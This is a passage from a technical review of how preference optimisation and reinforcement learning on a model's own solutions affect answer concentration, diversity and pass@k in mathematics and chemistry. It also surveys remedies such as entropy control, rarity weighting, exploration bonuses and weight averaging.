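The average dominant share rises in every case, and it is 0.68 for both the model with the highest pass@1 and the model with the lowest. Pass@8 also rises when answers only become more reliable, so only pass@100 distinguishes the newly solvable questions. Real training usually mixes these changes. Compared with RFT on MATH, the DPO model of Hwang and colleagues falls between the last two rows, because its samples agreed more, its accuracy was the same and its pass@k was lower.

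Any of the improvements in the table can be overfitting if it appears on the training questions but not on new ones.

### Comparing with the checkpoint just before

DPO is often the last of several training stages, so comparing the final model with the original base model mixes the effect of DPO with the effects of the earlier stages. Comparing two trained models with each other is also unreliable, because both may have got worse, as Rath and colleagues found on hard problems.

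A chemistry study shows how much the choice of checkpoint matters. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict the main product of a reaction, which software can compare with the recorded molecule. They fine-tuned it on explanations by a larger model, Kimi K3, and then applied RFT to its own correct solutions. The last stage was DPO on self-sampled pairs, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a small extra term that keeps the chosen solutions probable. Each of 28,747 training reactions supplied one pair, made of a random correct solution and the wrong solution whose molecule most resembled the right product. The authors then drew nine samples for each of 5,000 test reactions:

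| Model after | pass@1 (%) | Vote over nine samples (%) | pass@9 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Kimi K3's explanations | 28.7 | 46.1 | 63.8 |
| RFT | 38.9 | 51.7 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 41.6 | 54.0 | 67.9 |

Over the two self-training stages, pass@1 rose by 12.9 points and pass@9 by only 4.1. The authors conclude that self-training mainly made the model more likely to give answers it could already reach. But most of the change came from RFT. DPO added 2.7 points to pass@1, 2.3 to the vote and 0.5 to pass@9.

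Even DPO's small gain depends on the scoring rule. In a separate test with one sample per reaction, DPO raised accuracy by 3.9 points. The scorer accepted answers from responses that never closed their reasoning section, and DPO raised the share of such responses from 10.5% to 18.5%. Counting only answers given after the reasoning ended reduced the gain to 0.4 points, well within the margin of error.

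DPO's benefit also depends on the training that precedes it. It raised accuracy by 6.0 points when applied directly after the first stage, without RFT. A 27-billion-parameter model gained nothing measurable from either self-training stage. After the first stage, it already solved about two-thirds of the training reactions in all eight samples, which left few reactions that could supply a preference pair.

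Karouzos and colleagues found a similar dependence in the variety of a model's outputs. They studied the seven-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a model family with a public checkpoint for every training stage. The Think models first learned long reasoning from two teacher models, while the Instruct models learned from broader data. They measured variety as the average distance between outputs, over 15 tasks. In the Think models, SFT removed 62% of the base model's variety and DPO another 4%. In the Instruct models, SFT removed 38% and DPO another 23%. The finished Think and Instruct models kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety, so comparing only the first and last checkpoints would not have shown how much the effect of each stage differed. The DPO pairs came from a recipe called Delta Learning, not from the model's own right and wrong solutions.

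A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the preference loss from that of extra training. Separating them requires a control run from the same checkpoint, such as more RFT for the same number of steps.

### Comparing training questions with unseen ones

If a model has overfitted, correct answers make up a larger share of its samples on the training questions, while on unseen questions its most common answers become more frequent without being correct more often. If accuracy rises by similar amounts on both sets of questions, overfitting is a poor explanation for the concentration.

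Training and test accuracy should be measured with the same sampling settings when checking for overfitting. Aneesh and colleagues sampled the training reactions at temperature 0.9 with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and the test reactions at 0.6 with a limit of 16,384. After the first stage, their chemistry model was right in 16.6% of its samples on the training reactions and 31.0% on the test reactions, but because the settings differed, the higher test accuracy is not good evidence against overfitting.

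A drop in pass@k during training is not enough to diagnose overfitting, because the model's common answers to new questions may still have improved. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained a model with reinforcement learning on 2,000 competition problems. Pass@1 on those problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. Other models in the study, trained on GSM8K and MATH, lost some rare correct answers but still beat their base models at pass@1 on benchmarks outside the training data.

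Held-out questions can still appear in a model's training data. Karouzos and colleagues searched the Olmo 3 training data for 13-word sequences from their test questions. Overlap was at most 2% on nine of the 15 benchmarks, but 7–30% on the other six, including both MATH subsets.

A test set from the same source as the training data has the same quirks. The chemistry dataset often leaves out the reagent that drives a reaction, and 450 of its 457 test prompts for reductions list none. Kimi K3 usually answered that nothing would happen and scored 2.6% on reductions. The small model it had taught scored 43.8%, partly because it had learned how the dataset records such reactions. That knowledge generalises to unseen questions, but it does not require better chemical reasoning.

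### Separating right and wrong dominant answers

The average share of sampled solutions that give the most common answer combines questions where more agreement helps, because that answer is right, with questions where it hurts, because that answer is wrong. Separating the two requires grouping questions by whether the starting checkpoint's most common answer was right, keeping those groups fixed, and measuring how that answer's share changes with training. Regrouping after training would remove the corrected questions from the "wrong" group, leaving only those of its original questions that training failed to correct.

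The starting share should come from different samples than those used for sorting, because small samples overstate it, which can hide a later increase. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, dealt with a similar problem by using four of eight samples to select questions and the other four to score the models.

The split matters because average accuracy can improve even when the model stops solving some questions it used to solve occasionally. Yue and colleagues found this with Qwen2.5-7B on Minerva, a science and mathematics benchmark. After reinforcement learning, more questions had accuracy close to 100%, but more also had accuracy of zero, and fewer had accuracies of 10% or 20%. Yue and colleagues did not count the different wrong answers, so it is unclear whether these had converged.

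One DPO stage in the Olmo 3 experiment looks like hardening. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, DPO lowered the Think model's single-answer accuracy from 9.7% to 7.0%, its accuracy when voting over 16 samples from 7.0% to 6.6%, and its pass@16 from 21.5% to 13.8%. The average distance between its outputs also fell, from 0.119 to 0.074. Voting lowered accuracy for every model tested, including the base model, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to confident convergence on the misconception. They did not report what share of samples gave the dominant wrong answer, which would have tested this directly.

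They separated the loss of errors from narrowing among correct outputs by comparing the variety of all outputs with that of the correct ones alone. The balance between the two depends heavily on the task. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the loss in variety between the base model and the finished models remained when only correct outputs were counted. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, less than 10% remained, and mathematics fell in between.

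Their figures for the Instruct models before and after DPO show that the same training stage can have opposite effects:

| Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | Distance, all outputs | Distance, correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73 → 77 | 0.105 → 0.141 | 0.098 → 0.137 |
| MATH, algebra | 56 → 51 | 0.132 → 0.071 | 0.110 → 0.067 |
| MATH, geometry | 26 → 23 | 0.179 → 0.096 | 0.140 → 0.082 |

On GSM8K, DPO raised accuracy and made the correct outputs more varied. On both MATH subsets, it lowered accuracy and nearly halved the variety. About 70% of this loss of variety remained among correct outputs. The removal of errors cannot explain the rest, because errors became more common. The wrong outputs had probably become more alike. In the Think models, DPO slightly raised variety on both MATH subsets and on MBPP, another programming benchmark. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO can partly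 correct a distribution that SFT has made too narrow.

These distances describe the text that follows the reasoning, not the final answers. The measure for correct outputs covers only questions with at least two correct outputs, and the set of those questions changes between checkpoints.

### Comparing one new sample with many old votes

A majority vote over the starting model's samples shows what accuracy that model could reach by always giving its most common answer. If the trained model's accuracy with a single sample (pass@1) is higher, training has done more than make the model give those answers more often. If it is not, that change alone could explain the whole gain in pass@1.

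In the chemistry study, a single sample from the final model was right on 41.6% of reactions, while a vote over nine samples from the model before self-training was right on 46.1%. The vote matched or beat the single sample in eight of the ten reaction classes with at least 40 test reactions. The comparison favours the vote somewhat, because the vote ignores outputs that are not valid molecules, whereas a single invalid output counts as wrong.

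The trained model's own majority vote is just as important. If training only made the model give its old majority answer more often, a vote over many samples would give the same result before and after. The accuracy of the nine-sample vote rose by 7.9 points, from 46.1% to 54.0%, which suggests that some right answers had overtaken wrong ones. But some of this rise may come from less noise, because nine samples often miss the most common answer when its lead is narrow, and a more concentrated model needs fewer samples to show it. The starting model's vote was still improving at nine samples, the largest number tested, up from 44.2% with seven.

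After Tu and colleagues' first round of DPO on self-sampled mathematics pairs, the trained model's greedy accuracy was just below the accuracy of the starting model's eight-sample vote. The trained model's vote was right on 18 more of the 500 problems than the starting model's vote, while pass@8 stayed flat. These results are consistent with the model both repeating answers it already favored and becoming more reliable, with little sign that it could solve new problems.

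The finished Think model in the Olmo 3 study passed the test, with a single-answer accuracy of 93% on GSM8K, against 80.4% for a vote over 16 samples from the base model. But it had learned from the solutions of two teacher models, so the result is weak evidence about training on a model's own samples. A version trained from the base model with reinforcement learning on mathematics alone reached only 61.0%, well below the base model's vote.

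Two models can have the same average accuracy but be right on different questions. The direct check is to count the questions whose dominant answer changed, and how many of those changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

### Matching temperature, entropy and length

If training has only lowered the model's effective sampling temperature, raising the temperature should recover the lost answers. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched that of the base model at temperature 0.6. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the loss.

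A failure to recover the old answers at a higher temperature does not prove that training removed them, because a higher temperature also causes random slips that can ruin a long calculation. A fuller test would compare the models over a range of temperatures and match them on answer entropy as well as token entropy.

Temperature settings can affect output diversity much less than training does. When Karouzos and colleagues moved the Olmo 3 base model from its recommended settings to the ones they used for every model, the distance between its outputs fell by 11% on average. SFT reduced this distance by 62% in the Think models.

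The token limit can matter more. Yang compared 20 reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning, with their starting models and divided each change in pass@1 into three parts. "Finishing" is the gain from reaching an answer before the limit, "reliability" is the gain from being right more often after finishing, and "reach" is the gain on problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight samples. With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing made up 82% of the combined change from finishing and reliability.

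Raising the token limit often closed the gap between the trained and starting models. At a limit of 4,000 tokens, the trained models averaged 68% and the starting models 44% on problems where the trained models finished more often and scored higher. With about 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80% on those problems. Comparing answer shares at a tight limit can therefore make shorter writing look like better reasoning, especially if the comparison discards unfinished solutions.

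### Trying harder and unfamiliar questions

On an easy benchmark, the starting model may solve nearly every problem within a few dozen samples, which leaves few problems that only the trained model could solve. Tests on unfamiliar subjects measure whether training improved a skill that applies outside the training data.

Yang's physics results suggest that reinforcement learning can improve reliability on a subject it barely trained on. Nearly all the reinforcement-learning recipes trained on little or no physics. In 16 of them, the starting model already finished almost all its solutions within the training limit. Reliability on physics rose in all 16, by 3.2 points on average. It also rose in all 16 when Yang counted only problems both the starting and trained models finished, and in 12 the rise was clearly above zero. This is good evidence that overfitting is not the main effect of reinforcement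 learning, but it does not cover DPO.

In the chemistry study, Aneesh and colleagues used a different kind of unfamiliar test: they told the model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model abandoned 21.5% of its right answers before DPO and 32.3% after. When they drew a new sample instead, right answers were slightly more stable after DPO, with 25.1% replaced by wrong ones compared with 28.0% before. DPO can therefore make a model more likely to repeat a right answer when resampled, but also more likely to abandon it when told it is wrong.

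Hard subsets are often small, which makes their results unreliable. In the main chemistry test, DPO seemed to cut accuracy on oxidations from 41.8% to 21.8%, but another set of answers sampled from the same final model scored 50.9% on the same 55 reactions. The main test had used the same random seed for every reaction, so its errors may not have been independent.

### Does training expand what a model can solve?

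To test whether reinforcement learning made new questions solvable, Yue and colleagues drew many samples per question, in some cases 1,024 or more. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more questions with few samples, but the base models overtook them as the number of samples grew. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 samples. On AIME 2024, a base model solved nearly all the problems that its trained version solved.

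The method can detect expansion. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model across the whole range of $k$. The paper concludes that learning from a stronger teacher can add new reasoning patterns, while the reinforcement learning it tested mostly made existing ones more likely.

Wen, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) object that pass@k checks only the final answer. They argue that reinforcement learning promotes correct reasoning and reduces lucky guesses, so a base model's lead at large $k$ can include correct answers that its reasoning does not support. The concern is serious for AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, because 1,024 uniformly random guesses have a 64% chance of including the correct answer.

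Yue and colleagues had anticipated this and read solutions to problems the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were five of six and four of six. Guessing therefore does not explain most of the base model's successes in these samples, but the AIME sample is too small to settle the question for hard problems.

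Smaller experiments also point to sharpening. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model got wrong with greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model could already solve all 29 within 64 samples. Wu and colleagues had found much the same for repeated self-training. The paper still concludes that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

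*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard reinforcement learning has no successful solution to reinforce when every sample for a problem is wrong, which suggests a limit on what it can teach. This argument is strongest for a problem considered alone, because skills learned on other problems can still raise the model's chance of solving it. The paper argues that a suitable curriculum can move this limit. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a similar middle position, in which training sharpens the model's choices where the base model already succeeds but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

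Part of the disagreement may be about how large a change must be to count as new. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites several studies in which replacing a base model's tokens at a few decision points with the trained model's choices recovered most of the gain in accuracy. Changing a few decisions can lead to a solution the base model would almost never complete, even if each step was already possible for it.

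Yang's measurements suggest that expansion was small in most released models. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of four mathematics and physics sets. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of these wins held up on resampling or reading. Other researchers report that prolonged training expands the set of solvable problems. For ProRL v2, a model trained this way, Yang attributes the entire physics gain at the training limit to finishing, though this does not rule out expansion on other tasks.

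Neither Yue and colleagues nor Yang tested DPO. The chemistry study used self-sampled DPO pairs, but nine samples per reaction are too few to tell a new solution from one the model already produced on rare occasions. A correct answer with a probability of 2% is missing from nine samples 83% of the time, so DPO's half-point gain in pass@9 could come entirely from answers the model could give before training.

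## Ways to limit concentration, and what they cost

Remedies for answer concentration can change the training data, the loss, the reward or the finished model. Most of the evidence comes from related kinds of training, such as supervised training, preference learning on chat data and reinforcement learning. None of the experiments below counts distinct final answers before and after DPO on a model's own right and wrong solutions, so applying their results to that case requires some inference.

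### More questions and fewer pairs from each

In the MATH experiment by Hwang and colleagues, each question appeared about 19 times during DPO, which gave the model many chances to learn the answers to particular questions. Adding new questions addresses this more directly than adding new solutions to old ones. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a technical report on the Ling models, found that adding repeated prompts with different responses to DPO data did not necessarily help, and that unique, varied prompts worked better. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found no gain over SFT from 325 pairs built on only 65 prompts. The task was writing sonnets, and smaller sets of pairs improved results so little that the differences may be noise.

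New questions need answers, which cost money if people write them. *Beyond Pass@1* (2025) avoids this by having the model use its own correct solutions to write variants of training questions it often gets wrong. Each variant keeps the original answer, so it needs no new label. In reinforcement learning, this kept the model's entropy stable and raised pass@32 on competition problems. The method takes extra computing time, and a badly written variant could have a different answer, which would make its label wrong.

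A cap on pairs per question stops a few questions from dominating the data. With 30 samples, a question with 15 right and 15 wrong solutions could supply 225 different pairs, while one with a single wrong solution could supply 29. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used ten pairs per GSM8K question and reused solutions when there were too few. If a question had only two wrong solutions, each appeared in five pairs. Hwang and colleagues used each solution only once, so the same question would have supplied two pairs. Their rule should limit the squeezing effect more, because that effect grows when training keeps penalising a solution that is already unlikely. But it also leaves less training data. Neither group compared answer counts under different caps.

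### Fresh samples in each round

Sampling new solutions each round replaces rejected solutions that the model no longer writes. Pang and colleagues trained Llama-2-70B-Chat for four rounds, sampling 30 solutions per GSM8K question each time. Accuracy with greedy decoding rose from 55.6% before training to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% after successive rounds. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave only 74.8%, so a second round helped more than extra pairs from the first. But the second round also reset the reference model, so fresh samples may not explain the whole difference.

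On MATH, a vote over 32 samples beat greedy decoding by 6.3 points before this training and by 8.3 points after three rounds of it. The samples must still have varied enough for the vote to correct some errors, although the study did not count distinct answers.

Each GSM8K round required about 225,000 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model. The supply of pairs can also run out. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it fell from about 20,000 pairs in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000, because the model no longer got many of the questions wrong. The supply fell in the last round even though that round used a higher sampling temperature of 1.3.

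Drawing fresh samples does not guarantee variety either. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) tested online DPO, which draws new solutions throughout training. With a fixed reference model, token entropy was more likely to collapse on tasks with checkable answers than on other tasks. A run that periodically copied the current model into the reference did not collapse. If the KL penalty were effective, the fixed reference should have limited collapse more, because it should hold the model closer to its starting point. This is further evidence that the penalty does little in DPO when the labels are certain.

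### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Checking only the final answer lets through solutions that reach the right number through faulty steps. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) added three automatic checks. A program recomputes the arithmetic and requires at least 80% of the steps it can parse to be correct. It also checks for quantities that change value without explanation and for impossible values, such as a negative number of people.

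Zhang trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on its own GSM8K solutions for five rounds. The model started at 80.5% on GSM8K and 45.5% on MATH-500. Self-BLEU measures how much the wording of different solutions to one question overlaps, so a lower value means more variety:

| Solutions kept for training | GSM8K after five rounds (%) | MATH-500 after five rounds (%) | Self-BLEU, first → fifth round |
|---|---|---|---|
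| One at random, unchecked | 73.2 | 41.4 | 0.32 → 0.64 |
| Right answer | 85.8 | 46.2 | 0.31 → 0.41 |
| Right answer, passes all checks | 91.0 | 51.2 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| Same checks, with DPO added | 91.2 | 51.8 | 0.30 → 0.34 |

The checks improved both accuracy and variety of wording, and took about ten minutes of CPU time per round. They also discarded about 34% of the solutions with right answers. Some of these may have been sound, because the check for changing quantities only matches names and numbers in the text, though Zhang calls them lucky guesses. The stricter filter left 30,983 solutions to train on in the first round, instead of 46,836. Less training could itself have preserved variety, and a control run that discarded a third of the right solutions at random would separate this effect from that of the checks.

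DPO contributed very little here. The chosen solutions passed the checks and the rejected ones failed them, but both had the right answer, so the pairs did not favor one answer over another. Training lowered the loss only from 0.693 to 0.684, which at $\beta = 0.1$ corresponds to a gap of about 0.2 nats per pair.

More precise feedback on reasoning can still reduce variety. When Hwang and colleagues rejected only the first wrong step, both accuracy and concentration increased.

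### Protecting the chosen solution

Ordinary DPO can lower the probability of the chosen solution as long as the rejected one falls further. Pang and colleagues counter this by adding the SFT loss on the chosen solution, divided by its length $|y_w|$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the extra term, and they used 1 after trying four values. One round of training on the same pairs gave these greedy accuracies:

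| | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | ARC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| DPO with the added term | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |

On GSM8K, the chosen solutions lost probability under ordinary DPO and gained it with the added term. The gap between chosen and rejected solutions kept growing in both cases. The term mainly shifts to the chosen solutions some of the probability that the rejected ones lose. It may also make the model's solutions less varied, because repeated supervised training on a fixed set of solutions favours those solutions.

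DPO-Positive, another variant from 2024, adds a penalty only when the chosen solution becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. This prevents the drop without continually pulling the model towards the chosen text, but unlike IPO, it sets no finite target for the gap between chosen and rejected solutions.

*MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead weakens the penalty on the rejected response when it is nearly as good as the chosen one. It multiplies the rejected term in the DPO loss by the difference between the two responses' rewards, which range from 0 to 1. In one example, both responses calculate a printing time correctly, and their rewards are 0.95 and 0.91. DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen response from −14.3 to −121.5, while MaPPO raised it to −10.4. The log-probability of the rejected response still fell by 278 nats under MaPPO, compared with 400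 under DPO.

MaPPO improved scores on chat benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of mostly technical requests, from 45.5% to 59.2%. But if an answer key gives every right solution a reward of 1 and every wrong one 0, the two rewards always differ by 1 and MaPPO becomes ordinary DPO. It could help in mathematics only with a graded reward, which usually requires a separate reward model and is subject to that model's errors.

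### Controlling entropy separately

A KL penalty does two things at once. It keeps the model's outputs likely under the reference, and it rewards entropy. Slocum and colleagues give each its own coefficient, with $\alpha$ for entropy and $\beta$ for closeness to the reference. Their version of the DPO loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

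With $\alpha = \beta$, this is ordinary DPO. If $\alpha$ is larger and the reward is fixed, the optimal policy gives each whole solution a probability proportional to its probability under the DPO optimum, raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$. For example, if DPO gave two solutions probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, doubling $\alpha$ would change them to about 0.91 and 0.09. This keeps the solutions in the same order, whereas ordinary temperature can change the order of whole solutions because it acts on one token at a time.

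Slocum and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B model on general chat preferences and drew 128 solutions to each of 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH. On the hardest GSM8K problems, the new method's chance of producing at least one right answer in 128 samples was 10% higher than DPO's and 4% higher than that of DPO at a raised temperature. The new method matched DPO's 128-sample result with 84 samples. But standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, and settings with more entropy did worse when the model had only one attempt.

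The change also improved calibration on two multiple-choice benchmarks. DPO made calibration worse than in the starting model, while training with a larger $\alpha$ made it better, with about the same accuracy as DPO. These measurements used the probability of the answer letter, so they do not directly test how reliable the dominant answer's share would be after step-by-step reasoning.

With an answer key, this loss has no finite minimum either, so a larger $\alpha$ makes the push to separate right from wrong solutions fade sooner but does not remove it. A larger $\alpha$ also changes the pairs' initial weights. DPO starts by weighting every pair equally, whereas this loss gives more weight to pairs whose wrong solution was more likely than the right one. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a pair whose wrong solution was 100 times as likely as the right one starts with a weight of 0.61,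 and a pair with the reverse ratio starts with 0.39. This could focus training more on the model's common errors, but the experiments did not test it with right and wrong labels.

### Equal treatment of correct solutions

GRPO gives every correct sample the same score, but a common solution appears in more samples and therefore gets more total reinforcement. Its lead over equally correct alternatives can grow until they stop appearing at all. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, counter this by giving rarer correct solutions more weight. If a question has $n$ correct samples, sample $i$ gets the weight

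$$w_i = \frac{1-\tau}{n} + \tau\,\frac{1/\hat q_i}{\sum_j 1/\hat q_j}$$

where $\hat q_i$ is its probability as a fraction of the total for the $n$ samples, and $\tau$ sets how much of the weight depends on rarity. Three correct solutions with fractions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would each get a third of the weight under GRPO. At $\tau = 0.5$, they get 0.22, 0.28 and 0.50. The total stays the same, so the change redistributes reinforcement without adding any.

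Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 competition-style problems and averaged the results over five benchmarks. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@64:

| Starting model | GRPO (%) | GRPO with entropy bonus (%) | Uniform-correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 / 74.8 | 41.6 / 75.0 | 39.7 / 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 / 79.7 | 48.0 / 81.7 | 47.6 / 83.3 |
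| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 / 68.4 | 31.4 / 69.0 | 33.9 / 73.2 |

Pass@64 was 3.5 to 4.8 points higher than with GRPO. Single-sample accuracy fell by two points for the smallest model and hardly changed for the others. The largest gain on a single benchmark, 13.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, amounts to four problems out of 30. The fraction of equations that were unique to one correct solution rose from 0.182 to 0.215, whereas the entropy bonus lowered it to 0.154. An entropy bonus rewards any uncertainty, even between wrong solutions, so it doesn't necessarily produce a wider variety of correct solutions.

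Training took about as much compute as GRPO, but it also requires choosing $\tau$. The weights could be erratic for long solutions. If $\hat q$ uses the probability of the whole text, a solution that is five nats less likely than another gets 148 times the rarity weight. Much of the weight could then go to whichever correct sample is longest or most oddly worded.

When a question has one right answer, treating correct solutions equally preserves different methods of reaching it, which may help on other questions, but it does not directly keep wrong answers from converging.

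### A bonus for rare answers

Rewarding rare final answers directly targets the answer distribution. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) studied this in test-time reinforcement learning, which uses the majority answer as the training label. A sample whose answer appears $N_a$ times in a group of $G$ gets a bonus of $-c\log(N_a/G)$, where $c$ is a coefficient chosen in advance.

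To prevent collapse, the bonus must outweigh the reward for agreeing with the majority. Suppose seven of eight samples agree. Each of the seven earns 1 for agreement and a bonus of about $0.13c$, while the eighth earns only a bonus of $2.08c$. The eighth scores higher if $c$ is above 0.514. In general, the threshold is

$$c^* = \frac{1}{\log(G-1)}$$

It falls to 0.369 for groups of 16 and 0.241 for groups of 64, because a lone answer is rarer in a larger group and earns a larger bonus.

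This threshold applies only if the bonus is added before GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That deviation shrinks as the group nears agreement. With seven rewards of 1 and one of 0, it is 0.33, so dividing by it triples the majority's advantage. A bonus added after the division isn't scaled up in the same way, so the threshold for groups of eight rises to about 1.38 while the answers are still varied, and to 1.55 once they are nearly all the same.

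Hwang and Hwang tested the prediction with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed when at least 95% of the samples that gave an answer agreed. After 200 steps without a bonus, 66–79% of the eligible problems had collapsed, depending on the random seed. A bonus with $c = 0.6$, added before the division, reduced this to at most 1.9% in all six runs. The same bonus added after the division left 62–77% collapsed. In runs with other coefficients, the threshold was between 0.45 and 0.6 before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 after it, which agrees with the theory.

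The bonus prevented collapse but removed nearly all the improvement in pass@1 from training. Pass@1 was 35.4% before training, 48.1% after training without the bonus, and 36.5% after training with it. Pass@32 was 71.0% with the bonus and 56.1% without it. The model's solutions also became longer with the bonus.

The coefficient would not be safe to use in training with an answer key. If seven of eight samples are right, the right answer is also the majority, so the arithmetic is the same as before. With a coefficient above 0.514, the one wrong sample would score higher than the seven right ones. A weaker bonus would avoid this, but it might not keep the answers varied.

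### Higher temperature and averaged weights

Raising the temperature after training requires no new data and is easy to reverse, but it causes more random mistakes. In the mathematics tests by Slocum and colleagues, DPO at a temperature of 1.2 did poorly in nearly every comparison. In Hwang and Hwang's analysis, raising the temperature during majority-label training changes how fast collapse happens but does not prevent it.

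Another method averages the model's weights with those of an earlier checkpoint. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B on mathematics for ten epochs. During this supervised fine-tuning, pass@1 kept improving, while pass@k at larger $k$ peaked early and then fell. The fraction of distinct final answers among the Gemma model's 100 samples per GSM8K question also declined. Averaging each later checkpoint equally with the one from the first epoch restored almost all of the lost pass@k and also improved pass@1.

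Dang and colleagues explain the pass@k result by how accuracy varies between questions. If a model is right half the time on each of two questions, its average pass@1 is 50% and its average pass@8 is 99.6%. If it is always right on one and always wrong on the other, both averages are 50%. Long fine-tuning moved the model towards the second pattern. A high temperature moved it back but made single answers less accurate. Averaging reduced both the variation between questions and the average error.

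The averaged Gemma model also did 5–7% better on MATH-500 when a vote or a reward model chose among many samples, and it improved more steadily in later GRPO training. Averaging requires little beyond storing the earlier checkpoint and choosing the mix, and the result runs as fast as a single model. Most of the evidence comes from SFT on small models, though. For DPO, the benefit appears more limited. Under the linear approximation used by Sasaki and Sato, averaging with the starting checkpoint would halve the update without changing its direction. If training had raised a wrong solution from 50% to 99.3% against a right one, averaging would lower it only to 92.4%.

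### Wrong majorities and the value of one answer

A right answer can remain among the samples without becoming the most common one. Hwang and Hwang prove that, for a single question, an exploration term that treats all answers alike leaves their order unchanged. If a wrong answer has 60% of the samples and the right one has 20%, such a term might change the shares to 45% and 30%, but a vote over many samples would still pick the wrong answer. Correcting the vote requires information that distinguishes right from wrong, such as an answer key during training or a program that checks solutions afterwards. Training on other questions can also change the order, but not necessarily in favor of the right answer.

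The value of varied samples therefore depends on how well something can choose among them. In the experiment by Hwang and Hwang, a user who takes a single answer would prefer the model trained without the bonus, which is right 48.1% of the time. To do better with 32 samples from the model trained with the bonus, a selector must pick a right answer on at least 68% of the problems where one appears. The reward model they tried did so on about 80%, for an overall accuracy of 56.9%. With the same reward model, accuracy was 52.6% using samples from the collapsed model, trained without the bonus, and 60.3% using samples from the model before any training. With that selector, majority-label training lowered accuracy even when the bonus was used.

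One reliable answer is more useful than varied answers when nobody can check the alternatives, when each sample takes a lot of compute, or when the questions are easy enough that the first attempt is usually right. Variety helps more with programs that have tests and proofs that software can verify, because only one of many attempts has to succeed. It also matters between rounds of training, since a question needs both right and wrong samples to supply another preference pair.
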